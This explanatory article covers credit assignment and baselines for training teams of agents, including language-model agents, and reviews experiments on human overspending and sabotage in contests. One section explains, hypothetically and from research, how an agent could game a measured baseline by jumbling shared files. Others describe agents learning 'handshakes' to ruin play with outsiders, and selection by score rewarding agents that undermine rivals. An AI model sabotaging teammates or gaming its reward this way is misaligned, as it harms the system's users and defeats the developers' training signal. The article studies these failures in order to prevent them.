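A developer can remove much of the noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of what the agent would have earned anyway. Suppose agent 1's baseline is 0.85, the average of 0.9 for careful notes and 0.8 for hasty notes. Careful notes then score 0.05 and hasty notes −0.05. A negative score pushes the agent away from what it just did, so every attempt pushes agent 1 towards careful notes by 0.05. Without the baseline, careful attempts pushed it towards careful notes by 0.9 and hasty attempts pushed it towards hasty notes by 0.8, which also averages to a push of 0.05 towards careful notes.

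The average stays the same because an agent's probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting 0.85 every time weakens the push towards careful notes in half of the attempts and the push towards hasty notes in the other half, and these changes cancel. They would cancel for any constant, even a badly wrong one.

The baseline can vary, as long as its average is the same whatever the agent outputs, given the task and everything the agent had seen (Ben-Gal and Tong, Lemma 1). It can depend on how hard the question is, or on what teammates wrote without seeing the agent's output. A contribution signal is the joint reward minus such a baseline. All contribution signals give the same average update as shared reward, so the only advantage one can have over another is less noise.

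In 2017, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced an influential way to compute such a baseline, which they tried on teams of units in the video game StarCraft. An extra network called a critic learns to predict the joint reward Q from the actions of the whole team. Agent i's signal is then

Q(actual actions) − Σ πᵢ(a) × Q(same actions, but with a for agent i)

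where πᵢ(a) is the probability that agent i takes action a. In words, the method compares what the agent did with what it does on average, while holding its teammates' actions fixed.

Wolpert and Tumer had already proposed the same comparison under the name Aristocrat Utility. They saw that the average depends on the agent's current policy, so an agent that starts to learn from this payoff changes the payoff itself. Foerster and colleagues point out that this isn't a problem in a policy gradient method, because the baseline's average effect on the update is zero whatever the agent's policy is. Their method also doesn't require the developer to choose a default action to stand for the agent's absence.

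A language model's action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list. So Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, sample a few alternatives, rerun the rest of the task with each, and compare each result with the average of the others. If three versions of an agent's notes lead to scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the first gets 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15. They leave each message's own score out of the average so that a high score doesn't raise the baseline it is compared with.

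A poor baseline can add more noise than it removes. Ben-Gal and Tong split the noise of a contribution signal into three parts: a minimum that no baseline can remove, the distance between the chosen baseline and the best one, and the error in estimating the signal. The estimation error can be large in a routed system, where nobody grades the answers the router doesn't pick. One standard correction predicts a score for every answer. If the router picks an answer, the method adds the prediction error divided by the probability of picking that answer. At a probability of 0.05, an error of 0.3 becomes a correction of 6. The corrected scores are right on average, but a signal built from them may well be noisier than plain shared reward.

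Less noise allows larger training steps, because a step based on a noisy update may overshoot and make the system worse even when the update is correct on average.

### Two meanings of "without the agent"

A difference reward compares the joint result with the result without the agent. Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish two ways to obtain the result without the agent. Under removal, the developer deletes the agent and runs the rest of the system. Under retention, the developer keeps the agent but replaces its actual output with an average over its usual outputs.

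Suppose again that the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8, whatever it writes, and that agent 1 is correct 60% of the time. If both agents are correct, removal gives agent 1 a credit of 0, because agent 2's answer would have done just as well. Retention gives agent 1 a credit of 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32, because agent 1 did better than its average. Retention credit averages zero for every agent, so it can't help decide which agents to keep, but it is useful for training because it separates an agent's better outputs from its worse ones.

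Chen and colleagues object that removal measures the value of an agent's presence, not of the particular message it wrote. If agent 2 performs badly whenever it receives no notes, removal raises the credit for all of agent 1's notes by the same amount. Their ranking stays the same, so agent 1 still learns which notes are better. The problem arises when the developer compares credit across agents or stages, because each has a different amount added, and collecting more data doesn't correct this.

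Removal also requires a system that still works without the removed agent. A router can choose among the remaining answers, but in our example agent 1 has no result if nobody writes the answer.

### Why one number cannot describe an agent

Suppose two agents earn nothing separately but 1 together. If each agent had a fixed contribution, both contributions would have to be 0, because neither agent earns anything alone, but they would also have to add up to 1. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that fixed contributions can account for the value of every group only if the agents don't interact, meaning that each adds the same amount whoever else is present.

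They therefore let an agent's contribution depend on who is already there. The key is worth 0 by itself and 1 once the lock is present. These contributions add up to the group's value in whatever order the agents join only if each is defined as the value with the agent minus the value without it.

The Shapley value averages these contributions and gives each of the two agents ½. These equal shares don't show that either agent could reduce the result to zero by leaving. Computing the Shapley value exactly also requires the value of every possible group, and there are 1,024 groups for ten agents and more than a million for twenty. A difference reward requires only two values per agent, as Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note.

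Shapley credit can also teach the wrong behaviour, depending on how the developer fills in the missing agents. Suppose agent 2 has made a finding worth 1, and agent 1 can either make the same finding or a different one worth 0.4.

| Agent 1's score | Same finding | New finding |
|---|---|---|
| Full payment for own findings | 1 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value (by removal) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0.4 |
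| Shared reward | 1 | 1.4 |

The team gains only from the new finding, but the Shapley value gives agent 1 more credit for the duplicate, because agent 1 joins first in half of the orders and then gets full credit for the shared finding. The Shapley credit in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* splits a shared finding in this way and counts each wrong claim against its author. Splitting the credit is fairer than giving two members full credit for one finding, but it can still reward duplication.

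Ben-Gal and Tong explain that this can happen under removal, where most of the contributions in the average compare two teams that both lack members. An agent can raise its value to these imaginary teams without helping the real one. Only the comparison between the full team and the team without the agent is sure to give the right direction. Under retention, every contribution in the average is gradient-correct, so the Shapley value is too.

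A gradient-correct signal does not guarantee a good final result. If the agents with the lock and the key are both idle, neither can improve the result by acting alone, so training may leave them idle under either a shared reward or a difference reward.

### When an agent can move its own baseline

All these results require a baseline that does not depend on the agent's own output. As an example of what can happen otherwise, suppose agent 1 again prepares material for agent 2, and the system scores 0.9 with agent 1's help. To measure the baseline, the developer removes agent 1's notes and has agent 2 redo the task from the shared files, which gives a score of 0.7. Agent 1's credit is the difference, 0.2.

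Now suppose agent 1 can also edit the shared files. It jumbles them and explains in its notes how to find things. The joint score falls to 0.8 because some material is lost. But without the notes, agent 2 can make little sense of the files and scores only 0.3, so agent 1's credit rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

| | Joint score | Measured baseline | Credit | Baseline from a run without agent 1 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
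| Agent 1 helps | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Agent 1 spoils the files | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If agent 1 does each half the time, the measured baseline pushes it towards spoiling the files by ½ × 0.5 − ½ × 0.2 = 0.15. A baseline from a separate run without agent 1 pushes it towards helping by 0.05, as shared reward would. The measured baseline alone creates the incentive for sabotage, even though the agents are on the same team and no prize is at stake.

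A separate run gives a reliable baseline only if it starts from the same point. Chen and colleagues can restart a team from any stage because, in their systems, everything an agent reads is in the written record. If the outcome also depends on something outside the record, such as an unsaved file, their guarantee no longer holds. In our example, restarting agent 2 from the saved conversation but with the spoiled files would reproduce the bad baseline of 0.3.

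*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) proves with a small example that hidden conditions can make it impossible to tell whether an action helped or hurt. In a concrete version, an agent restarts a server whenever a hidden fault is present and never otherwise, and every run succeeds. Perhaps the restarts prevented failures and would have been harmless without the fault. Or perhaps they were unnecessary and would have caused failures without the fault. The records are the same in both cases, but the average effect of a restart is positive in the first and negative in the second.

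When agents work in sequence, an agent's baseline must also leave out later agents' actions if those actions depend on what it did. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses the average joint reward given only the task and the earlier agents' actions. If agent 1 goes first and is equally likely to help or to spoil the files, its baseline is 0.85 and its credit is 0.05 for helping and −0.05 for spoiling. This credit includes both agent 1's direct contribution to the result and its effect on how well agent 2 works. Agent 2's baseline may depend on the notes and the state of the files, since agent 2 can't change what happened before its turn.

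Researchers have seen agents learn to lower a score that is subtracted from their reward. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) wanted to produce teams that play cooperative games in different ways. The obvious objective was a team's score with its own members minus its score with players from earlier teams. They describe how this objective leads agents to learn "handshakes". In the cooking game Overcooked, for example, a player might put a plate in an odd place and watch whether its partner picks it up. If the partner doesn't, the player knows it is an outsider and ruins the game. This lowers the subtracted score, even though the two teams may cook in much the same way.

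To fix this, the researchers started players in a random situation, taken from play with either kind of partner, and rewarded them for playing well with their own team from there. Players can then no longer rely on a handshake to tell whether they should cooperate. The researchers wanted the subtracted score to be low, as a sign of a different strategy, whereas a developer who uses a baseline does not. But in both cases, the agent can gain by doing damage that lowers only the subtracted score.

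In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in a program that generates difficult teammates for another agent to practise with. The program looks for teammates that do much better with an ideal partner than with the agent in training. Adding a bonus for doing well with the ideal partner does not prevent sabotage, because a teammate can still behave badly in situations that arise only with the agent in training, without reducing its bonus. Wang and colleagues therefore also require teammates to play well with an ideal partner starting from every situation that comes up during training.

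### When scores become money or selection

Ben-Gal and Tong note that agents' training signals don't have to add up to the joint reward. When they don't, the agents have no fixed prize to fight over. In the first table of this section, for a result worth 0.9, shared reward gave out a total of 1.8 and difference rewards gave out 1.1.

Payments in money, however, have to fit a budget. If four agents are all essential to a result worth 100, each has a difference reward of 100, so the designer would owe 400. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give this kind of case in *The Shapley Value* as a reason for needing some system of weights. The Shapley value would pay each agent 25.

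*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies how a platform such as YouTube might divide a fixed budget among creators, who know their own costs and decide whether to take part. One rule pays each creator a fraction of the budget equal to the creator's difference reward divided by the total value. The other uses the Shapley value instead of the difference reward. Suppose the budget is 100, two creators make the same video, with the two copies together worth 1, and a third creator makes a different video, also worth 1. The Shapley rule pays 25, 25 and 50. The difference rule pays 0, 0 and 50 and leaves half the budget unspent.

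The difference rule stays within the budget if contributions have diminishing returns, a condition that excludes cases like the four essential agents. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the difference rule always has an equilibrium in which every creator makes a definite choice, while the Shapley rule may have none. If each creator's cost is tiny compared with the budget, any such equilibrium under the difference rule reaches about half of the best value the budget could buy.

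That guarantee holds because a creator stays out only if the payment would not cover its cost. A creator who stays out and whose cost is 1% of the budget would therefore add at most about 1% to the current value. The members of the best affordable team together cost at most 100% of the budget, so adding the missing ones would raise the current value by at most about 100%. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that no fixed payment rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half.

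But this guarantee concerns only who takes part. When the total is the sum of the agents' contributions, both rules pay each agent in proportion to its share. This is the proportional-prize contest, in which B gained by undoing A's repairs. The agents in *Compensation Design* cannot undo each other's work, because their only choice is whether to take part.

Computing time and selection can have the same effect as money. Suppose a developer trains four agents on difference rewards but gives extra computing time to the one with the highest score, or keeps only that one for the next version. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, but only one agent can come first. An agent can then gain by lowering a rival's score as well as by raising its own, as in the earlier model where a designer copied the top earner. Each agent's training signal might still be gradient-correct, but selection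 between them would favour those that got ahead at the others' expense.

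## Laboratory experiments on overspending and sabotage

The models so far assume that agents care only about their own payoff and calculate it correctly. To see what people do in the same situations, economists pay volunteers, mostly students, to take part in laboratory contests. The experimenter sets the prize and the price of each action, and can see everything the players do. This is most useful for studying sabotage, since Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field records of it outside sport.

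### Spending above the equilibrium

Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory test of Tullock's contest in 1989. Pairs of participants competed for $8 with r = 1, so the Nash equilibrium was for each to spend $2. They spent $2.24 on average, 12% more than the equilibrium amount. Most later experiments found a much bigger gap. *Behavior in Contests* (Sheremeta, 2014) reports median overspending of 72% across 30 experiments.

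Overspending here means spending more than the Nash prediction, though total spending may still be less than the prize. If two players compete for a prize of 100 and overspend by 72%, they spend 86 in total and gain an average of 7 each. Four players who overspend by the same percentage would spend 129 in total and lose an average of about 7 each. Sheremeta lists eight studies in which participants lost money on average.

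### Why people overspend

One explanation for overspending is that people enjoy winning. Sheremeta had groups of four compete 30 times for a prize of 120, where equilibrium spending is 22.5 each, and then once more for a prize of zero. He told them they would have to pay for their effort in this last contest and get nothing if they won. More than 40% spent something anyway, and other researchers have since replicated the result.

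If a win is worth w to a player apart from the money, the player should act as if the prize were V + w. To overspend by 72%, players would have to value the win itself at 72% of the prize. But the correlation between what people spent when the prize was 0 and what they spent when it was 120 was only 0.31, so joy of winning probably explains only part of the overspending. Some of those who spent money to win a prize of 0 may also have been confused.

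People may also want to earn more than their rivals, which is the motive called spite in the evolutionary model. When Mago and colleagues fitted a model with both motives to their data, 67% of participants behaved as if they cared about being ahead and 51% as if they enjoyed winning. But spite is a limited explanation for overspending, because in the evolutionary model it raises spending by only a third in groups of four.

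Players also overspend by mistake. A player who picks a number at random between zero and the prize spends half the prize on average, which is always more than the equilibrium. Sheremeta tested this by capping spending at either 60 or 40 in groups of four competing for a prize of 120. Neither cap changes the equilibrium of 22.5, but random choices would average 30 under the cap of 60 and 20 under the cap of 40. Participants spent 29.3 on average under the cap of 60 and 21.0 under the cap of 40.

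Lowering the cap turned 30% overspending into slight underspending. Joy of winning and spite alone don't predict this change, because both caps allow spending above 22.5. The result is good evidence that mistakes contribute to overspending, but the lower cap also restricted the keenest players, so the other motives may still have played a part. Mistakes are also the explanation that applies most easily to software, since an agent that explores at random will overspend if its range extends far enough above the equilibrium.

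Sheremeta thinks these are mistakes in people's own choices, not in what they expect of their rivals. He argues that a player who expects a rival to spend anything other than the equilibrium amount does best to spend less than that amount. This is true with two players but not with four. If the prize is 100 and a player expects three rivals to spend 25 in total instead of the equilibrium 56, the player's best choice is 25, which is more than the equilibrium 18.75. But no belief about rivals can justify spending more than a quarter of the prize, so in groups of four, wrong beliefs could explain spending at most a third above equilibrium.

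Finally, people may misjudge probabilities, for example by treating a small chance of winning as larger than it is. Baharad and Nitzan calculated that, with a standard estimate of this bias, fifteen players would together spend about 105% of the prize instead of 93%. This increase is small compared with the 72%. When Sheremeta wrote his review, nobody had directly tested the link between this bias and overspending.

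Risk aversion doesn't help, because more cautious participants spend less.

Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy compared a lottery for the whole prize with a division in proportion to spending. The equilibrium is the same in both, but people hardly overspent when they shared the prize. We can't tell from this whether joy of winning or misjudged probabilities caused the overspending in the lottery, since a shared prize has no winner and no odds to misjudge. A designer who only wants to reduce waste can divide the prize without knowing the cause.

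Some of the overspending may also result from the experimental setup. Price and Sheremeta found that participants who had to earn their starting money spent less in the contest than those who received it for free.

### Prize spread, language and communication

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, tested Lazear's prediction that a wider prize spread increases both effort and sabotage. Their 336 students played in groups of one employer and three workers and kept the same roles for 30 rounds. In each round of the main version, the employer chose the total pay and one of five prize spreads from 0 to 192. Each worker then chose an effort level from 0 to 100 and a sabotage level from 0 to 50. Each unit of sabotage lowered each rival's output by one unit. The worker with the highest output, which also depended on luck, won the larger prize.

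Workers increased both effort and sabotage as the spread widened, but by less than the theory predicted. For every 100 added to the spread, effort rose by 11 instead of the predicted 29, and sabotage rose by 4 instead of 8. Since each unit of sabotage lowered the output of two rivals, output per worker rose by only about 3.

The instructions in this version avoided loaded words, so participants chose "number A" and "number B". In another version, Harbring and Irlenbusch called the players "employer" and "employees" and used the word "sabotage". In a third version, the four players could send each other text messages. The table shows averages per worker.

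| Version | Pay | Effort | Sabotage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | Fixed | 24.9 | 5.7 | 13.6 |
| Neutral wording | Tournament | 37.9 | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| "Sabotage" named | Fixed | 22.2 | 2.3 | 17.6 |
| "Sabotage" named | Tournament | 39.4 | 9.9 | 19.6 |
| Messages | Fixed | 35.5 | 1.4 | 32.6 |
| Messages | Tournament | 46.8 | 8.2 | 30.4 |

Workers did some sabotage even under fixed pay, where it cost them money and could not win them anything. Calling it "sabotage" lowered the overall average from 9.5 to 7.1, but judging from the table, the word seems to have reduced sabotage mainly where workers had nothing to gain from it. In tournaments, the drop from 11.0 to 9.9 was too small to distinguish from chance. The version that used the word also introduced the workplace roles, so the word may not explain the whole effect.

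Messages had a much larger effect. Average sabotage fell to 4.4, and output more than doubled, from 15.4 to 34.7. A large part of this came from a change in the pay scheme. Employers who could exchange messages with their workers chose fixed pay 60% of the time, compared with 29% without messages, and nearly half of all their contracts combined fixed pay with the higher wage. The workers responded with more effort. But the effect of messages on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, so the agreements seem to have held only while more rounds remained.

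Higher total pay also made workers try harder, but it did not reduce sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch explain that extra effort rewards a generous employer and improves a worker's own chances of winning, while giving up sabotage would reward the employer but lower those chances.

### When rivals judge the work

Outside the laboratory, disparaging a colleague's work is often easier than destroying it. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) studied this with 160 students who spent half an hour preparing real letters to job candidates. The students printed each letter, addressed the envelope by hand and put it in a box. Afterwards, each of the eight students in a session counted the others' envelopes and rated their quality, as did a supervisor. A US Postal Service letter carrier provided an independent check.

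Students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality, under the piece rate. In the tournaments, the best performer also received $25. The supervisor alone decided the winner in one tournament, while rivals' counts and ratings also affected the decision in the other.

| Average per student | Piece rate | Tournament, supervisor judges | Tournament, rivals judge too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes completed | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
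| Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted output according to rivals | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The bonus increased output when only the supervisor judged. When rivals also judged, students produced less than under the piece rate, and their rivals undervalued that output by about two envelopes. In nine blatant cases, a student reported that a rival had completed nothing.

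Carpenter and colleagues attribute the fall in output to students' expectation of unfair treatment. Only 60% of students in this tournament expected rivals to report their output correctly, compared with 88% across the whole experiment. Once the analysis takes this expectation into account, the tournament no longer appears to reduce output. But students answered the question about their expectations at the end of the session, so some who had done little may have been looking for an excuse.

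Even the successful tournament was expensive. The experimenters paid the $25 bonus and another $9.40 in piece rates to get about 9.4 more adjusted envelopes from eight students. An employer would have to sell each extra envelope for about $3.67 to break even.

Students also undervalued one another's work by almost one envelope in the tournament where their ratings had no effect on pay. That result was only marginally significant, but it suggests that competition can make people less generous even when they have nothing to gain.

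### Rank without a prize

Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, removed the prize. Their 585 participants decoded numbers into letters for a flat wage of one euro per two-minute round. They were in groups of three that changed after every round, and they could read magazines instead of working.

Without feedback, participants solved 23.2 items per round. When the computer showed them how they ranked in their group, they solved 28.8, though rank did not affect their pay. In another version, participants could pay five cents to remove one item from a rival's score. About 7% did so in any round, and 35% did it at least once in ten rounds. Those who sabotaged in a round spent a fifth of that round's wage on it. When the best performer also received a picture of a gold medal and the worst received one of a donkey hat, the share who sabotaged at least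 once rose to 51%.

When sabotage was possible but there were no medals, participants solved an average of 25.5 items, and sabotage then reduced the average score to 25.1. This was 3.7 items lower than with ranking alone. Sabotage destroyed only 0.4 of those items, and the other 3.3 were lost because participants made less effort. Participants worked less after a rival had sabotaged them. Those who never sabotaged anyone also worked less, even in rounds when nobody sabotaged them.

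Another version let participants buy extra points for themselves at the same price. More people did this in a given round (15%), but output before these purchases stayed at 28.1. Buying points may discourage others less than sabotage does because it leaves their work intact.

Charness and colleagues also made the ranking less certain by showing participants only approximate scores for their rivals before they decided whether to sabotage. This didn't reduce sabotage. In the standard tournament model, a noisier comparison should weaken the incentive, but that model concerns a money prize, and the noise in this experiment was at most two items either way.

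### Attacks on whoever is ahead

The theory predicted that the ablest contestant would suffer the most sabotage. In the envelope experiment, students mainly undercounted the output of rivals who had produced more than they had, and only when the count affected pay. A rival who led by four envelopes would lose about one of them in the count, on average. In the decoding experiment, participants tended to attack whoever ranked just above them, not necessarily the leader. They also attacked rivals with the same score. Some who had been attacked earlier took revenge on strangers, because the computer never showed who was responsible.

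In *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013) conclude that leaders attract more sabotage, which weakens the incentive to work hard early on, as in the earlier model with several rounds.

### Competitive bonuses in teams

Many employers pay for joint results and add a bonus for the best individual. *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams?* (Dutcher, Oexl and colleagues, 2024) tested this combination with 66 teams of four. Everyone earned a quarter of a point for each unit their team produced. In each round, they chose how hard to work and how much to help or sabotage each teammate. After eight rounds without a bonus, they played eight with a bonus of 100 and eight with a bonus of 500, in varying order. Each member's chance of winning the bonus equalled their share of the team's output.

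The experimenters chose the rules so that the bonus should leave output unchanged in equilibrium, because extra effort and lost help cancel out. Some members were twice as productive as others. In teams made up entirely of the less productive type, the averages were as follows, with negative help meaning sabotage:

| Bonus | Effort: predicted | Effort: observed | Help per teammate: predicted | Help per teammate: observed | Team output: predicted | Team output: observed |
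|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 | 23.6 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 156 | 197 |
| 100 | 28.5 | 33.3 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 156 | 144 |
| 500 | 103.5 | 57.8 | −21.5 | −5.5 | 156 | 187 |

The smaller bonus almost eliminated help and added only a little effort. In teams with at least two of the more productive members, it clearly reduced output, for example from 605 to 483 when all four members were the more productive type. The larger bonus raised effort enough to bring output back to roughly its level without any bonus, so the employer would have paid 500 without increasing output.

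With the larger bonus, the members in the table also sabotaged each other only about a quarter as much as the theory predicted for people who care only about money. Dutcher and colleagues take this as a sign that people dislike sabotage. The members also worked much less than predicted, whereas people in contests usually overspend.

The rounds without a bonus always came first. Cooperation in experiments often fades with time, so some of the drop in helping could have occurred without the bonus, although the statistical analysis adjusts for the round.

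### Sabotage that brings no gain

A bonus may encourage sabotage even when it doesn't make sabotage pay. Zhang and Bayer (2025), in *Sabotaging a Teammate without Reason*, had 394 students in Wuhan play a simple game in pairs for 20 rounds, with a new random pairing within a group of four each time. A player's own points depended on both choices:

| | The other refrains | The other sabotages |
|---|---|---|
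| Player refrains | 98 | 58 |
| Player sabotages | 98 | 59 |

Sabotage reduced the victim's score by about 40 points and earned the saboteur nothing, except one point if the other player also sabotaged. Players saw the choices labelled only as A and B.

In the control version, the instructions called the other player a teammate. In the bonus version, a player who sabotaged alone received a 30-point bonus and a 30-point deduction, so the final points did not change. A third version kept the bonus but called the other player a rival and described the bonus as a reward for outscoring the rival.

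In the first round, players sabotaged about 15% of the time in all three versions. From the second round to the nineteenth, the rates implied by Zhang and Bayer's figures were 14% in the control version, 24% with the bonus and 34% with both the bonus and the rival wording. Average earnings over the whole game were 92.2, 88.7 and 85.0 points, in the same order. The difference between the control and rival versions has strong statistical support, but the separate effects of adding the bonus and then the rival wording are less certain.

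Players reacted to sabotage differently across the versions. Among those who refrained in the first round but were sabotaged by the other player, 95% refrained again in the control version, compared with 56% with the bonus and 43% with the rival wording. Zhang and Bayer think the bonus made players more competitive. Players in the rival version also learned after each round who had won the bonus, so this feedback may have mattered as much as the word "rival".

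This complicates the earlier test for sabotage, which was to change the reward scheme and see whether the damage stops. If the new scheme is also described differently, the description alone may change how people behave.

### Small stakes, abstract harm and short relationships

The sums in these experiments were small. Harbring and Irlenbusch's students earned about €19 in two hours, and destroying an item in the decoding experiment cost five cents. Charness and colleagues argue that people who sabotage for so little would sabotage more for higher stakes. That seems likely when sabotage can win a large prize, but it is less clear when rank is the only motive, because someone willing to spend 20 cents to sabotage a stranger might not spend a month's salary on it.

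The harm was mostly abstract too. Nobody needed the decoded letters, and in several experiments sabotage was just a number or a letter on a screen. People may find it easier to lower a number than to ruin a colleague's project. Participants also saw sabotage listed among their options and couldn't be fired for choosing it. Some may have chosen it because they thought the experimenter expected them to. But people may also behave better when they know a researcher is recording their choices.

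The experimenter also sets the cost of sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch made sabotage more expensive than effort, to represent the trouble of hiding it, and a different cost would have changed how much participants sabotaged each other. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what increases or reduces sabotage than about how common it is at work.

Finally, the participants were together for two hours at most. Colleagues who expect to work together for years have more to lose from a feud, and they usually don't know which contest will be their last. They also have time to find out who sabotaged them and retaliate, which the anonymous players in the decoding experiment could not do.

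## Evidence from workplaces and sport

The best evidence from outside lab experiments on students comes from people who pack vegetables for a living. Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, recruited 630 experienced packers from villages in West Bengal, India, and paid them by tournament. The largest prize in the main experiment was 1,000 rupees, in an area where a day's work usually pays 400 to 600.

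### Packing tomatoes for a prize

The packers worked in groups of three. Each had three minutes to pack as many tomatoes as possible into a wooden basket while keeping the quality of the packing high. A packer's score was the number of tomatoes multiplied by a quality rating between 0 and 1, so 110 tomatoes with a rating of 0.7 scored 77. The highest score in the group won. In the main experiment, which involved 540 of the packers, three schemes divided the same total in different ways (in rupees):

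| Prize spread | Winner gets | Each of the others gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 600 | 400 | 1,400 |
| 500 | 800 | 300 | 1,400 |
| 800 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,400 |

Each packer worked under two of these schemes, with new partners each time. For a third round, the packer chose one of the two schemes and joined others who had made the same choice. One round, picked at random, counted for pay.

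In half of these sessions, an expert with 14 years in the trade counted the tomatoes and rated the packing. In the other half, each packer's two rivals did this. The expert secretly judged those baskets too, so the gap between his figures and the rivals' measures sabotage. Honest rivals might also disagree with him, but there is no obvious reason for honest disagreement to grow with the prize spread.

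The table shows averages for packers who worked under both the smallest and the largest spread.

| | Expert judges, spread 200 | Expert judges, spread 800 | Rivals judge, spread 200 | Rivals judge, spread 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes, expert's count | 89.1 | 102.6 | 87.2 | 103.3 |
| Quality, expert's rating | 82% | 85% | 83% | 72% |
| Score, from expert's figures | 73.3 | 87.1 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
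| Tomatoes, rivals' count | – | – | 86.1 | 98.9 |
| Quality, rivals' rating | – | – | 77% | 51% |

When the expert chose the winner, the larger spread raised the average score by 19%. The packers worked faster without packing any worse. When rivals chose the winner, the packers sped up just as much, but the quality of their work fell, and the score rose by less than 3%, which could be due to chance.

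Rivals also marked each other down more when more money was at stake. With the small spread, they left about one tomato out of the count and took 6 points off the quality rating. With the large spread, they left out four tomatoes and took off 20 points. In every pair of schemes, sabotage reduced the quality rating by a larger percentage than the count, perhaps because nobody can prove that a rating, unlike a count, is dishonest. In 30% to 40% of groups, the rivals' figures ranked the three packers differently from the expert's.

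Real quality may have fallen because packers stopped taking care over work that they expected their rivals to mark down. Dugar and Kamei attribute the fall to speed, but packers under the expert were just as fast at the large spread, and their quality held up. The scoring formula doesn't explain the fall either. If rivals take a fixed amount off the rating, an extra tomato adds less to the score, while better packing adds almost as much as before.

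Widening the spread from 200 to 500, the middle scheme, left the average score at 78.4 when the expert judged but raised it by 9% when rivals judged. The evidence that sabotage cancels the benefit of a wider spread therefore depends on the comparisons that include the largest spread.

### Choosing to avoid the contest

For the third round, the percentages who chose the larger of their two spreads were:

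| Spreads on offer | Expert judges | Rivals judge |
|---|---|---|
| 200 or 500 | 98.9% | 56.7% |
| 200 or 800 | 100% | 8.9% |
| 500 or 800 | 100% | 23.3% |

With the expert judging, nearly all the packers chose the larger spread. If they cared only about money and effort, they would all have chosen the smaller one, because every scheme pays 467 rupees on average and a larger spread makes everyone work harder for it. Dislike of risk would also favour the smaller spread. Dugar and Kamei conclude that the packers valued winning for its own sake, like the students who spent money to win a prize of zero. Overconfidence could have the same effect, since every packer may expect to win though only one in three can.

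When rivals judged the work, most packers avoided the largest spread in pay. In an additional version, also judged by rivals, 90 packers chose between two schemes. The first paid 450 rupees to the winner and 300 to each of the others, and the second paid 1,250 and 250. The second was worth 233 rupees more on average, or about 78 after allowing for the one-in-three chance that the round counted, yet 60% chose the first. They had already worked under the second, where rivals gave an average quality rating of 45% to work that the expert rated at 71%.

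Packers whose rivals had marked them down more under the larger spread were also more likely to choose the smaller one. But this analysis includes the packers whom the expert judged, with their sabotage set to zero, so part of the link just reflects the difference between the two kinds of session.

The students in the envelope experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm could not choose how they were paid, so it couldn't show whether they would have avoided the contest. Avoidance is among the hardest losses to observe, and the packers' third-round choices measure it directly. The packers were also doing a version of their normal job, and the tomatoes went to market afterwards.

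The experiment has limits. The main sessions with rivals as judges took place in December 2023, and those with the expert six and eleven months later in other villages. That can hardly explain why 9% chose the largest spread in one case and 100% in the other, but it may have affected the smaller differences in output. Participants could sabotage each other only through a false report, not by damaging tomatoes. Partners were also anonymous strangers, so nobody had to face a colleague afterwards. Dugar and Kamei add that the results may not apply to knowledge work, where sabotage can be subtler, such as stealing an idea.

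Most firms also rely on managers rather than outside experts to judge performance, and managers may have their own reasons to misreport it. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (2019) cites research showing that managers inflate ratings and keep them within a narrow range to avoid the consequences of telling the truth.

### Withheld help and slow picking

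Most other workplace studies measure something close to sabotage, such as withholding help. In Drago and Garvey's survey of Australian employees, people tended to help each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. Chowdhury and Gürtler take this as a sign that sabotage matters in real workplaces, since sabotage is the opposite of help. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, more cautiously call withheld help a weaker form of sabotage. That caution seems right, because an employee competing for promotion may have less time for colleagues without wishing them any harm. A survey also can't rule out that firms with strong promotion incentives differ in other ways that reduce helping, such as giving people more separate tasks.

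Relative pay can also fail because workers cooperate to limit their output. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, studied fruit pickers whose pay depended on their output relative to their co-workers', so anyone who picked faster lowered the others' pay. When the farm changed to piece rates, the average picker's productivity rose by at least 50%. Under relative pay, the pickers had held back to protect one another's pay, but only where they could watch each other. They held back more when they worked beside friends.

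The pickers slowed themselves down, although Dugar and Kamei list this study among examples of workers obstructing their colleagues. The employer still lost a lot of output. The pickers' reason for holding back also differs from the one in the tournament models, where contestants do it to avoid becoming a target. The pickers seem to have had a tacit agreement, which they could enforce because they saw each other every day. The packers couldn't enforce such an agreement because they never learned who their partners were.

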